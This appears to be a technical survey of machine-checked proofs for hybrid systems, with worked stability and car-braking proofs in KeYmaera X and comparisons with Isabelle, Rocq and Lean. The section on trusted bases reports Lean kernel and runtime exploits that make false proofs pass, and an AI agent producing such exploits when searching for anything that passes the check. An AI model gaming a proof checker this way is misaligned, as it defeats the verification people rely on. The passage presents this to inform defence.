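# Machine-checked proofs for hybrid systems, control and Lyapunov stability in KeYmaera X, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

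## Hybrid systems, stability and proof assistants

Formal verification of a control system means proving mathematically that a controller and the machine it steers, such as a car, train, aircraft or robot, behave together as they should, and having a computer check every step of the proof. Engineers have long written such proofs by hand, and some contain mistakes. Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues (2024), in *How Deduction Systems Can Help You to Verify Stability Properties*, cite a case where researchers redid a manual stability proof for an inverted pendulum in a proof assistant, found errors and repaired them. The subject draws on the theory of differential equations and the logic of computer proof.

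### Flows and jumps

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes in terms of its present value. For a room that cools toward an outside temperature of 5 degrees, one such equation is T′ = −k(T − 5), where T is the temperature, T′ is its rate of change over time, and k measures how easily heat escapes through the walls. The equation and the starting temperature together determine the temperature at every later moment. The flow of the equation is the map that takes a starting state and a time to the state reached at that time. For the room, the flow has a formula, T(t) = 5 + (T(0) − 5)e^(−kt). Usually the flow has no convenient formula. Even a pendulum with friction has none for its angle over time, as Tedrake (2024) notes in *Underactuated Robotics* before turning to methods that do not need one.

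If the room also has a thermostat, it switches a heater on when the temperature falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. While the heater runs, the equation gains a term for the incoming heat. The temperature still changes continuously, but the heater's setting jumps. A system that changes in both ways is a hybrid system. Platzer treats aircraft, cars, trains and robots as hybrid systems in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*. In a car under computer control, position and speed follow a differential equation, while several times a second the software sets a new acceleration, which holds until the next decision. A proof must also cover the car's motion between decisions, when the software is not supervising it.

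### Safety, liveness and stability

A safety claim is that the system never reaches a bad state. Symbolaris' *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* gives an example from train control. A train at position z with speed v and braking power b is allowed to travel as far as a point m. If v² ≤ 2b(m − z) at the start, then z ≤ m in every run of the controller. Dividing the condition by 2b gives v²/(2b) ≤ m − z, which means that the train's stopping distance is at most the distance it has left at the start. The model usually leaves the controller some choices, so the claim has to hold for all of them.

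Liveness means that a system eventually reaches a goal. Safety does not imply it, since a train that never leaves the depot is safe. Differential dynamic logic (dL), the logic behind the prover KeYmaera X, expresses liveness as the existence of at least one run that ends in the goal. If the controller has choices, this guarantees only that the train can arrive, not that it will. For motion under a single differential equation, the two guarantees are equivalent. The runs then differ only in how long they last, so if some run ends at the goal, the motion gets there at some time.

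Stability concerns how a system behaves near an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays if it starts there. Roughly, a small disturbance should remain small and ideally die out. On a cold day, the room with the thermostat cycles between 19 and 21 degrees indefinitely and has no equilibrium, so the question of stability does not arise, though the room can still satisfy safety and liveness claims. A car that holds a constant speed has an equilibrium if the state measures deviations from that speed.

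### Stability in epsilon and delta

An equilibrium x₀ of a flow Φ(t, x) is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every starting state x within distance δ of x₀, Φ(t, x) stays within distance ε of x₀ for all t ≥ 0. The margin δ may depend on the tolerance ε, but a proof must show that one exists for every ε, however small. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and all trajectories starting in some neighbourhood of it converge to it.

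A pendulum shows how these notions differ. Without friction, its hanging position is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, because a slight push leaves it swinging at the same small amplitude forever. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lyapunov stability* shows that with friction the hanging position is even exponentially stable, meaning that nearby trajectories approach it at an exponential rate. The upright position is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable with or without friction.

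The definition in the same encyclopedia entry includes an easily overlooked condition that solutions from nearby starting points be unique and exist for all later time. Tedrake uses the equation x′ = −x + x³ to show that stability can be local, since every solution starting strictly between −1 and 1 converges to 0. The solution starting at x = 2, however, goes to infinity by time ½ ln(4/3), about 0.14, and does not exist after that. Textbooks often assume that solutions exist for all time, as do Doll and Shames (2026) when they recall the classical theory in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*. In a proof assistant, this assumption becomes a hypothesis that anyone applying the theorem must prove.

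The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove claims about all future time without a formula for the flow. His method is to look for an energy-like function V, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, that never increases along trajectories. Such a V is called a Lyapunov function. If the system is x′ = f(x), the chain rule gives the rate of change of V along a trajectory as V′(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V. This rate is called the Lie derivative. It depends only on V and f, so it can be computed without solving the equation.

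Stability follows from V by a short argument. Given ε, there is a level c > 0 low enough that the region around the equilibrium where V ≤ c fits inside the ball of radius ε. Since V is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, some smaller ball of radius δ fits inside that region. A trajectory that starts in the smaller ball starts with V ≤ c, and V never increases, so the trajectory stays in the region, and so within ε of the equilibrium. If the Lie derivative is strictly negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Under the stronger condition that V′ ≤ −αV for some α > 0, V decays at least exponentially, with V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt).

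### A damped oscillator, worked in full

Take a mass on a spring with friction, in units that make all the constants equal to 1:

x′ = v, v′ = −x − v

Here x is the position, v the velocity, and the rest state is (0, 0). The obvious candidate for V is the mechanical energy, ½(x² + v²). Its Lie derivative is xv + v(−x − v) = −v², which is never positive, so the rest state is Lyapunov stable. But the strict condition fails because −v² is zero whenever v = 0, including at the turning points of the swing, which are away from the rest state. Tedrake has the same problem with the pendulum and solves it with LaSalle's invariance principle, an extra argument about where trajectories can remain.

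A better choice of function avoids the detour. Let V = x² + xv + v². Its partial derivatives are 2x + v and x + 2v, so

V′ = (2x + v)v + (x + 2v)(−x − v)
 = 2xv + v² − x² − 3xv − 2v²
 = −(x² + xv + v²) = −V.

Hence V(t) = V(0)e^(−t) exactly. (The derivative of e^t·V(t) is zero, so that product is constant.)

Decay of V is not yet decay of distance, and for that one has to compare V with x² + v². Two identities do it:

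V − ½(x² + v²) = ½(x + v)²
(3/2)(x² + v²) − V = ½(x − v)²

The right-hand sides are squares and cannot be negative, so V always lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times x² + v². Let r be the distance from rest, so that r² = x² + v². Then

½ r(t)² ≤ V(t) = V(0)e^(−t) ≤ (3/2) r(0)² e^(−t),

and therefore r(t) ≤ √3·e^(−t/2)·r(0). From a start at distance 1, the state at time 10 is within √3·e^(−5), about 0.012, of rest. The definition of Lyapunov stability holds with δ = ε/√3, and since the bound tends to zero, the rest state is asymptotically stable.

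The estimate is loose early on, because √3·e^(−t/2) stays above 1 until about time 1.1, while the energy calculation shows that r never increases. A stability proof needs only a valid bound, so this does no harm. A machine has to check only one derivative, two polynomial identities, a fact about exponential decay and the existence of the solution.

### Invariant sets and barriers

A set of states is invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. Regions of the form V ≤ c are the standard examples, and for the oscillator they are tilted ellipses around the rest state.

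A barrier certificate applies the same idea to safety. It is a function B that is positive on all unsafe states and negative or zero on all permitted starting states, with a condition on its Lie derivative that prevents trajectories from crossing from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. Tedrake's version requires B′ ≤ 0 everywhere. Requiring B′ < 0 only where B = 0 is also enough, but the inequality must then be strict, which is easy to overlook in a handwritten proof. For example, if x′ = 1 and B = x³, the Lie derivative 3x² is zero at the boundary x = 0, so the weak inequality holds there, yet the state still moves from negative B to positive B.

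Suppose the oscillator starts at x = 1 with v = 0, where V = 1, and a wall stands at x = −1.2. For a given x, the minimum of V over all v is ¾x², so V is at least 1.08 at the wall or beyond it. The function B = V − 1 is therefore positive on all unsafe states. Its Lie derivative is −1 wherever B = 0, so B never becomes positive and the mass never hits the wall.

With the wall at −1.1, the lower bound drops to about 0.91, so this B no longer separates the start from the wall. Solving the equation shows that the mass still does not hit the wall, since it overshoots only to about −0.16. A failed certificate is therefore not evidence that the system is unsafe, only that a better certificate is needed. With the wall at −0.1, the mass does hit it, even though the equations of motion make the rest state asymptotically stable, so a proof of stability does not prove safety.

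### What a checked proof rests on

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks each step. The steps are tiny, so users rely on tactics, which are programs that construct parts of a proof for them. Tactics can be large and full of bugs. Edinburgh LCF, a system of the 1970s, introduced a safeguard against these bugs. As Paulson recounts in *50 years of proof assistants*, its designers put the rules of inference in a small proof kernel and used the programming language's type system to ensure that only the kernel could create theorems. A faulty tactic may then fail to find a proof, but it cannot produce a false one. Lean provides the same safeguard differently. A proof in Lean is a term whose type is the statement to be proved, and the kernel checks that the term has that type. A tactic such as ring, which proves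 polynomial identities like the two above, must produce such a term.

The kernel belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked result to hold. Problems reported in 2026 showed that this base extends beyond the kernel's logic. In July, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 announced a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted, and with it a proof of any statement. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.1, released in August, list further soundness bugs in the kernel. They also list a memory fault in the underlying runtime system, which an attacker could exploit on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and errors in older versions of GMP, the library that does arithmetic on large integers. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described how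 the security firm had got Lean 4.33.1 to mark a nonsensical proof of that theorem as correct. The attack exploited a low-level function for slicing strings and did not involve a flaw in the kernel's logic.

These were crafted exploits, and an engineer trying to prove something about an oscillator is very unlikely to produce one by accident. That is less reassuring when the proof comes from an AI system searching for anything that passes the check. OpenAI's internal models found one of the August bugs, and an OpenAI agent then produced two working exploits of it. The main defence is to run a proof through several independently written kernels. Lean (2026) lists at least three besides the official one. Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, caught both of the agent's exploits but accepted a bogus proof that relied on another August bug, so the defence is good but incomplete. A more ambitious approach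 is to verify the checker itself. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, proved parts of Lean's kernel correct and found a soundness bug along the way.

Checking a proof with more kernels does not catch a wrong definition. Doll and Shames point out that Lean offers no guarantees about definitions, and that a slight change to one can make a wrong statement provable. For example, suppose the definition of Lyapunov stability said "there is a δ ≥ 0" instead of "there is a δ > 0". Then δ = 0 would always work, because no state lies at a distance less than 0 from the equilibrium, so the condition on trajectories is vacuously true. Every equilibrium would count as stable, including that of an upright pendulum, and every kernel would accept the proof. People have to guard against this by reading the definitions, proving them equivalent to the textbook ones, and testing them on cases with a known answer.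 The differential equation is also a definition, so if it omits the slack in a car's steering column, the theorem is about a car without slack.

The statement of the theorem needs the same scrutiny. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* examined lean-zip, a data compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. It describes two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification ruled out, and the other was in Lean's runtime.

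### Solvers for the arithmetic

Once a certificate has been proposed, the remaining proof obligations are mostly inequalities over the real numbers. Two kinds of automatic tool can attempt to prove them.

Quantifier elimination is an algorithm that decides statements about polynomial inequalities over the reals. It takes a formula with "for all" or "there exists" and returns an equivalent formula without them. For example, given the statement that x² + d·xv + v² is positive for all x and v except at the origin, it would return −2 < d < 2. If the formula has no free parameters, the result is true or false. The algorithm can in principle settle every polynomial obligation, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and it does not extend to sine and cosine in general. Because of this last limit, Gleirscher and colleagues replaced sin θ by θ and cos θ by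 1 − ½θ² in their pendulum model, so their machine-checked proof concerns the simplified pendulum.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that satisfy a formula, or reports that there are none. To prove that V is positive except at the origin, one needs the solver to report that no other point has V ≤ 0. If the solver returns such a point, anyone can check it by substitution. If it reports that there is none, one must either trust a large and complicated program or require evidence that a kernel can check. For the oscillator, the identities with the squares provide this evidence easily, since multiplying out confirms them however they were found. For harder inequalities, the evidence can be long, or the solver may not produce any.

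### Four provers and one question

KeYmaera X is a prover built specifically for hybrid systems. Its users state claims in dL about hybrid programs, which combine assignments, tests, choices and loops with differential equations. Its developers put the kernel at about 2,000 lines of code, but the *KeYmaeraX slides* from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) count real quantifier elimination among the prover's soundness-critical parts, and the prover relies on outside software such as Mathematica to do it.

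Isabelle is a generic proof assistant that originated in Cambridge and Munich. Its most common form, Isabelle/HOL, uses higher-order logic and includes a substantial library of mathematical analysis.

Rocq, formerly Coq, is a general proof assistant with a relatively small kernel. Users can also extract certified programs from it in languages such as OCaml and Haskell. It has several competing analysis libraries, so each project must first choose which formalization of the real numbers to use.

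Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and most of its mathematics is in a single community-maintained library, Mathlib. Mathlib has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website, and more than 220,000 theorems, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*.

Doll and Shames argue for using one general library for these proofs rather than a separate logic for each domain. In Mathlib, results about stability and results about signals passing through a feedback loop share definitions, so they can be combined without translation. General concepts let a single theorem cover continuous, discrete and hybrid systems, and the trusted base shrinks to the kernel and the definitions, with no outside solver. But two of these three advantages concern mathematics already in the library, and a library built mainly by pure mathematicians may lack what a control engineer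 needs.

The case for a dedicated logic is that its designers could build in rules for differential equations. The proof rules of dL work on these equations directly, without solving them. Symbolaris reports that the rules suffice to prove every true invariant of a differential equation that real arithmetic can express, and to refute every false one. A general library doesn't provide this just by being large. The two approaches can also be combined. Researchers have embedded dL inside general proof assistants, where its rules become theorems that the host's kernel checks.

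## KeYmaera X: proving that a car stops in time

KeYmaera X takes as input a single formula of differential dynamic logic, which contains models of the controller and the machine and a claim about how the two behave together. A car that must stop before a line is a good first example because it is small enough to prove by hand but still involves a choice, a reaction delay and a differential equation.

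### Hybrid programs and their formulas

Hybrid programs have six constructs. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the grammar

α, β ::= x := e | ?Q | x′ = f(x) & Q | α ∪ β | α; β | α∗

where x is a variable, e and f(x) are arithmetic terms and Q is a logical formula. Each program relates starting states to the states in which its runs can end. One starting state often allows many runs, because a program may choose freely between branches, repeat a loop any number of times and stop a differential equation at any moment. This freedom stands for whatever the modeller does not know, such as what another driver will do, or prefers to leave open.

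The box formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from there. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run, so it means the same as ¬[α]¬P. A run of a differential equation can end at any moment, so a box formula about one covers the whole motion. Boxes and diamonds can be nested. For example, [α]⟨β⟩P means that after every run of α, there is a run of β that ends with P true.

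Most constructs have a rule that replaces a box formula by formulas about simpler programs:

| Program | What a run does | Rule for the box formula |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e, in no time | [x := e] p(x) ↔ p(e) |
| ?Q | goes on if Q is true, and otherwise does not count as a run | [?Q] P ↔ (Q → P) |
| α ∪ β | follows α or β | [α ∪ β] P ↔ [α] P ∧ [β] P |
| α; β | follows α, then β | [α; β] P ↔ [α] [β] P |
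| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, or not at all | loop induction |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | follows the equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true | solution, invariants, cuts, ghosts |

Other familiar constructs are abbreviations. "If Q then α else β" is (?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β). *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) shows that assigning an arbitrary number to x needs no new construct either, because x′ = 1 ∪ x′ = −1 can carry x to any real value.

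A proof has to show that a formula is valid, meaning true in every state, and this exposes hidden assumptions. Platzer's example is a formula about a bouncing ball that starts at height H and is supposed to stay between 0 and H. The formula is not valid as first written, because the ball might start with an upward velocity, gravity might have the wrong sign, or the ball might leave the ground faster than it landed. Platzer's repaired version assumes that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downward and that a bounce preserves speed.

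### The model

The car is at position x with speed v and must not pass m. It can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and its controller runs at least every ε seconds. The claim is

b > 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ ε > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [(ctrl; plant)∗] x ≤ m

with

ctrl: (?safe; a := A) ∪ a := −b

plant: t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

safe: m − x ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the test succeeds. The variable t is a clock, and the condition t ≤ ε means that each stretch of motion lasts at most ε seconds before the controller runs again. The condition v ≥ 0 keeps the car from rolling backward. *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic (2016)* points out for a similar car that, without this condition, a negative acceleration would eventually make the velocity negative.

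The claim depends on both the delay and the test. Platzer verifies a simpler car model that picks one of two accelerations at the start and keeps it for an unlimited time. That car is safe only if both accelerations are negative.

### The proof, rule by rule

The outermost construct is a loop, so the proof begins with loop induction, which needs a formula J, the loop invariant. J must hold at the start and imply the claim, and one pass through the loop must preserve J.

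The claim x ≤ m is itself too weak to serve as J. A car one centimetre before the line at 20 metres per second satisfies it and breaks it almost at once. The right choice is the stopping condition,

J: v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

The invariant J holds at the start by assumption. It implies the claim because v² is never negative and b is positive, so m − x cannot be negative. We still have to prove J → [ctrl; plant] J. The rule for sequences turns this formula into J → [ctrl] [plant] J, and the rule for choices splits the result into one case for braking and one for accelerating.

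In the braking case, the assignment rule puts −b in place of a. The equations x′ = v, v′ = −b have a simple solution. After s seconds the speed is v − bs and the position is x + vs − bs²/2. Substituting these into the two sides of J gives

(v − bs)² = v² − 2bvs + b²s²

2b(m − x − vs + bs²/2) = 2b(m − x) − 2bvs + b²s².

Braking reduces both sides of J by the same amount, so J still holds.

In the accelerating case, the test becomes an assumption. After s seconds the speed is v + As and the position is x + vs + As²/2. For J to hold there, the distance at the moment of the decision must satisfy

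m − x ≥ (v + As)²/(2b) + vs + As²/2.

Since (v + As)² = v² + 2A(vs + As²/2), the right-hand side equals v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(As²/2 + vs). Because v and A are nonnegative, this expression grows with s, and s is at most ε. The worst case is therefore s = ε, where the inequality is exactly the controller's test. This completes the proof and shows where the test's formula comes from. No weaker test would preserve J for the full ε seconds.

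With b = 5, A = 2, ε = 0.1 and v = 20, in metres and seconds, the car needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to brake. If it first accelerates for 0.1 seconds, until the next decision, it covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second, which adds 0.804 metres to its braking distance. The extra distance is therefore 2.814 metres, which equals 2.01 multiplied by A/b + 1 = 1.4. The controller may accelerate only if the car is at least 42.814 metres from the line.

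A controller that tested only for the 40 metres would be unsafe. At 40 metres from the line, it could let the car accelerate for a tenth of a second, and even with full braking after that, the car would cross the line at about 5.3 metres per second. No fixed safety margin works for all speeds, because the required margin grows with speed. At 40 metres per second it is 5.6 metres, twice as much as in this example. The proof covers every such case because b, A, ε and m are symbols in it rather than numbers.

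### Equations without a usable solution

Solving the equation worked because the solution is a polynomial. Suppose air resistance also slows the braking car, so that v′ = −b − cv² with c ≥ 0. The solution now contains a tangent, which quantifier elimination cannot handle.

A differential invariant lets one prove a property of a differential equation without solving it. To show that an inequality p ≥ q persists along the equation, one proves that it holds at the start and that p′ ≥ q′ throughout the domain Q, where p′ and q′ are Lie derivatives, which require only differentiation. For the car with air resistance, the left side of J changes at the rate 2v(−b − cv²) = −2bv − 2cv³, and the right side changes at the rate −2bv. Since v ≥ 0 implies cv³ ≥ 0, the left side's rate never exceeds the right side's, so the stopping condition still holds with air resistance.

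Sometimes the derivative has the right sign only because of another fact about the motion. A differential cut proves that fact first and then adds it to the domain, where later steps can use it. The solution of the accelerating car's equations can be added this way. Let v₀ and x₀ be the starting velocity and position. The first cut is v = v₀ + At, which holds because both sides change at the rate A. The second is x = x₀ + v₀t + At²/2. Its left side changes at the rate v and its right side at the rate v₀ + At, and these are equal by the first cut. The two formulas can come from an unreliable program, because each cut still has to be proved. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues report in *KeYmaera X* that their prover, unlike its predecessor KeYmaera, keeps equation solvers out of its trusted kernel.

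A differential ghost adds a variable that is not in the model. Suppose a coasting car obeys v′ = −v, and the claim is that its speed v stays positive. The derivative of v is negative, so v > 0 is not a differential invariant. Add a variable y with y′ = y/2, and start it at 1/√v, so that vy² = 1. The derivative of vy² is −vy² + 2vy(y/2) = 0, so vy² remains equal to 1 and v must stay positive. The new equation has to be linear in y. Otherwise y could go to infinity in finite time, which would end every run of the enlarged system early. False claims about later times would then become provable, because no run would last long enough to violate them.

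### What completeness promises

If the equations are polynomial, as Platzer's statement of the theorem requires, these rules can determine whether any candidate invariant expressible in real arithmetic is true. Extensions cover other functions, such as exponentials and sines. The result is unusual because most methods for checking invariants can fail to confirm a true one.

However, the theorem does not supply the candidate invariant. A safety claim can be true without being an invariant, as x ≤ m was for the car, and the proof then needs a stronger formula that is invariant. KeYmaera X includes a generator, Pegasus, that searches for invariants. For complicated systems, Platzer sees an advantage in letting the designer supply the critical ones.

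For whole hybrid programs the guarantee is weaker. Every valid dL formula has a proof if all true statements about differential equations, or all true statements about discrete programs, are assumed, but no algorithm can list either set. Platzer also notes that safety is undecidable even for very simple classes of hybrid systems, with no procedure guaranteed to eventually confirm every safe system or to eventually detect every unsafe one. The theorems also don't bound running time, and a proof may end in an arithmetic formula that is decidable in principle but infeasible to decide in practice.

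According to Symbolaris, dL can prove every true safety property of a differential equation over a bounded period, provided that the set of starting states is compact and the property is open (typically, defined by strict inequalities). Qian and Platzer (2026) put a related result to practical use in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*. Fast numerical tools can compute bounds on an equation's solutions, but their code is long and hard to verify. Qian and Platzer convert the tools' results into dL proofs so that nobody has to trust the tools.

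One example is x′ = x², with a starting value between 1 and 1.25 and a duration of 1/8. The tool's candidate is the polynomial z + z²t, where z is the starting value, with an error of at most 1/8 in either direction. From z = 1.25, the polynomial gives about 1.445 at the end and the exact solution is about 1.481, well within the bound. The proof covers every starting value and every moment in between. KeYmaera X can check such proofs without changes to its kernel, and a specialised checker written in Lean 4 is fast enough for benchmarks from the field's annual competition. The work also uncovered soundness bugs in two existing unverified reachability tools.

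### A small core and a large helper

When Fulton and colleagues presented KeYmaera X in 2015, its kernel had about 1,700 lines of Scala and 49 axioms, and it has grown only slightly since. For comparison, *Formally verified differential dynamic logic* (Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, 2017) puts the soundness-critical part of SpaceEx, an automatic tool for linear hybrid systems, at about 100,000 lines.

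The kernel is small because of uniform substitution. In many provers, a rule is a pattern with side conditions, and each rule needs its own code to check them. In KeYmaera X an axiom is one fixed formula with placeholders, such as [x := f] p(x) ↔ p(f), and a single operation fills the placeholders in. That operation has to refuse some requests. Replacing f by 1 and p by the fixed statement x = 1 would give

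[x := 1] x = 1 ↔ x = 1.

The left side is always true, because x has just become 1, but the right side is true only if x was 1 already. The substitution introduces x where the program changes x, so the kernel rejects it. The kernel uses this same check for all axioms.

Fulton and colleagues present a tactic for a car that either accelerates or coasts and must never go backward. The tactic specifies the invariant v ≥ 0, works through the program construct by construct and solves the differential equation at the end. Their general-purpose tactic can find the rest of the proof when given only the invariant. The kernel guards against faulty tactics in the same way as Edinburgh LCF. The parser and printer would add another 1,700 lines to the kernel, but the developers keep them out by having the prover print each formula, read it back and compare the two versions.

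Every branch of a proof ends in arithmetic, which the small kernel passes to much larger programs. KeYmaera X's website recommends Mathematica for the best functionality, with the free Wolfram Engine as an alternative and the built-in SMT solver Z3 as a less capable option. Since 2020 the design has separated the arithmetic tools, which must be correct, from helpers such as the invariant generator, whose mistakes can only make a proof fail. A user therefore has to trust the kernel, the Scala and Java software that runs it, and whichever arithmetic tool the proof used.

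There are ways to reduce the last of these. The prover stores arithmetic facts as lemmas, which a second tool can check. A better remedy is a witness, meaning evidence simple enough for a small checker. The arithmetic in the accelerating case has one. Call the amount by which the distance exceeds the requirement the surplus. Then

surplus after s seconds = surplus for ε seconds + (A/b + 1)(A(ε² − s²)/2 + (ε − s)v).

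The test makes the first term on the right non-negative, and every factor in the second term is also non-negative, so anyone can confirm the inequality by multiplying out the brackets. KeYmaera X gained a search for sum-of-squares witnesses in December 2020. The most thorough remedy is to verify a quantifier elimination algorithm. Researchers have done this in Rocq and Isabelle, but Mathematica remains the recommended tool.

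### Proving the logic itself correct

A short kernel is easier to inspect, but its axioms could still be false. Bohrer and colleagues therefore proved the soundness of dL twice, once in Isabelle/HOL and once in Rocq (then called Coq). They defined programs and formulas as data, specified what each one means, and proved that the axioms are valid and that uniform substitution preserves validity. The Isabelle version took 14,614 lines, and the Coq version took 9,364 lines of specifications and 16,406 lines of proofs.

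The work exposed one exploitable bug in KeYmaera X, in bound renaming, which changes the name of an assigned variable. In dL, x′ has its own value even when no differential equation is running, so the formula [x := x′] x = x′ is valid. The faulty operation turned it into [y := x′] y = y′, which is false whenever x′ and y′ differ. No existing code in the prover depended on the bug, and the developers fixed it. Renaming was the only part of the core without a proof on paper, which suggests that the paper proofs had done much to keep bugs out of the rest.

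Neither version covered real arithmetic, so users had to leave arithmetic facts unproved or prove them separately in the host prover. In Coq, Bohrer and colleagues could prove only the easy direction of the axiom for differential ghosts. The harder direction needs the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees that differential equations have unique solutions. Isabelle's libraries included this theorem, but Coquelicot, the analysis library used for the Coq version, did not.

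Their proofs also yielded working proof checkers for dL inside Isabelle and Coq, though not a stand-alone replacement for KeYmaera X's kernel. These checkers provide an independent check, but they have a larger trusted base because they depend on the host prover's larger kernel and on the definitions in the formalization. KeYmaera X has since adopted a faster substitution algorithm, and KIT's *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems* lists an Isabelle verification of that algorithm too.

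PVS, another general proof assistant, also has an embedding of dL. Qian and Platzer list it with KeYmaera X, Isabelle and Rocq as a system that could check their reachability proofs. Platzer also mentions a PVS formalization of a temporal extension of dL, which can express properties of the states a program passes through. An embedding can be deep or shallow. According to Symbolaris, a deep embedding represents formulas as data, as Bohrer and colleagues did, and is needed to prove theorems about the logic itself. A shallow embedding translates formulas into the host's language, so users can work with its usual tactics.

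Researchers had formalized hybrid systems in PVS long before. Bohrer and colleagues describe a 2001 formalization that checked invariants only at the jumps between discrete states and needed explicit solutions for the motion between jumps, so it could not have handled the car with air resistance in the way shown above.

### A proof about too few runs

None of this protects against a bad model, and the test ?Q makes it easy to write one. The proof doesn't cover runs that fail a test, so a misplaced test can exclude the runs that end in an accident.

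*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic (2022)* constructs such a case. A car approaches an obstacle, and its controller checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle before the next decision, which leaves no room for braking. At 20 metres per second, with the numbers used earlier, the controller would accept a gap of 2.01 metres. The model can still be proved safe. At the start of each pass through the loop, the environment chooses a new position for the obstacle, and a test keeps only runs in which the obstacle is at least a braking distance away. If the car has come too close, the run can continue only if the obstacle jumps back. The loop invariant requires only that the car has not passed the obstacle, so it does not reveal the problem.

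*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic (2022)* uses a similar test but a stronger invariant, which requires the car to be at least a braking distance from the obstacle at the end of every pass. The faulty controller would break this invariant the first time it accelerated from the minimum distance. An engineer who reviews a dL proof should therefore read the tests and the invariant as carefully as the claim. The paper's model also uses nondeterminism to let the ordinary driving software request any acceleration within the physical limits, so the proof does not depend on how that software works.

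### Larger systems and Java code

Much larger studies also combine a loop, a controller and a differential equation, as the car model does. Researchers used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, in work on the European Train Control System, adaptive cruise control, aircraft avoidance manoeuvres and surgical robots. Platzer reports that researchers have used KeYmaera X to verify obstacle avoidance for ground robots, the train control model of the US Federal Railroad Administration, and ACAS X, the Federal Aviation Administration's next-generation system for avoiding collisions in the air. More recently, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring (2026)* modelled part of the self-driving software Autoware as a loop of this kind and stated safety and liveness claims about a vehicle that follows waypoints. The runtime monitoring addresses whether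 the real vehicle behaves like the model, which a proof about the model does not establish.

KeYmaera X now changes slowly. Version 5, from August 2022, let users define functions such as the exponential and sine by the differential equations they solve. Version 5.1.2, which LS-Lab (2025) released in July 2025, contains two small fixes. The logic is developing faster. KIT lists two papers at a 2026 conference on automated reasoning, one of them on refinement between models that mix differential and algebraic equations. Language models have begun to write the proofs. A log in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games (2026)* shows version 5.1.2 running such a proof for a system with a temperature limit. The script supplies a loop invariant with two alternatives and calls Z3 for the arithmetic, and the steps in the log take milliseconds. The kernel treats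 a script from a language model like any other tactic, so users do not have to trust the model that wrote it.

The controller in a hybrid program calculates with exact real numbers, but the controller in a car is code in a language such as Java, whose integers can overflow. Engineers usually deal with this difference by rewriting the software as a hybrid program, but this obscures the software's structure, and they must still justify the translation. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps each part in its own logic. Its framework can combine any two program logics that meet a small set of conditions, and the programs of both can then occur in the same loop.

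Their case study is again a car approaching a stop sign. A Java method computes the acceleration, and a hybrid program almost identical to the plant above describes the motion until the next call. KeY, a prover for Java programs, handles the method, and KeYmaera X handles the hybrid program, each with its existing rules. Teuber and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the rules for combining logics are sound. They also showed that, under the usual assumptions, reasoning about the combination is no harder in principle than reasoning about its parts. Full automation of such mixed proofs is still a long-term aim.

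## KeYmaera X: proving stability

A safety proof in dL starts from fixed regions, such as everything beyond a stop line, but a stability proof must cover every tolerance ε. In *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021), Tan and Platzer handle this by placing quantifiers around dL's existing box and diamond modalities.

### The definition as a formula

For the equation x′ = f(x) with its equilibrium at the origin, stability is the formula

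∀ε>0 ∃δ>0 ∀x (‖x‖² < δ² → [x′ = f(x)] ‖x‖² < ε²)

Here x is a list of variables, and ‖x‖² is the sum of their squares. Once ε and δ have values, the rest of the formula is an ordinary safety claim that treats every state outside the ε-ball as unsafe. The box covers the whole motion, so the formula needs no time variable. The formula compares squared norms because dL has no term for the norm itself, as *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) notes.

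Attraction, the other half of asymptotic stability, also needs a diamond:

∃δ>0 ∀x (‖x‖² < δ² → ∀ε>0 ⟨x′ = f(x)⟩ [x′ = f(x)] ‖x‖² < ε²)

The diamond and box together mean that the state eventually enters the ε-ball and stays there. The diamond alone would accept a trajectory that enters the ball and leaves again. If the origin is stable, the inner box is unnecessary, because stability guarantees a smaller ball from which no trajectory leaves the ε-ball, and reaching that smaller ball is enough. Tan and Platzer prove this simplification inside dL and use it in their later proofs. In general, neither stability nor attraction implies the other.

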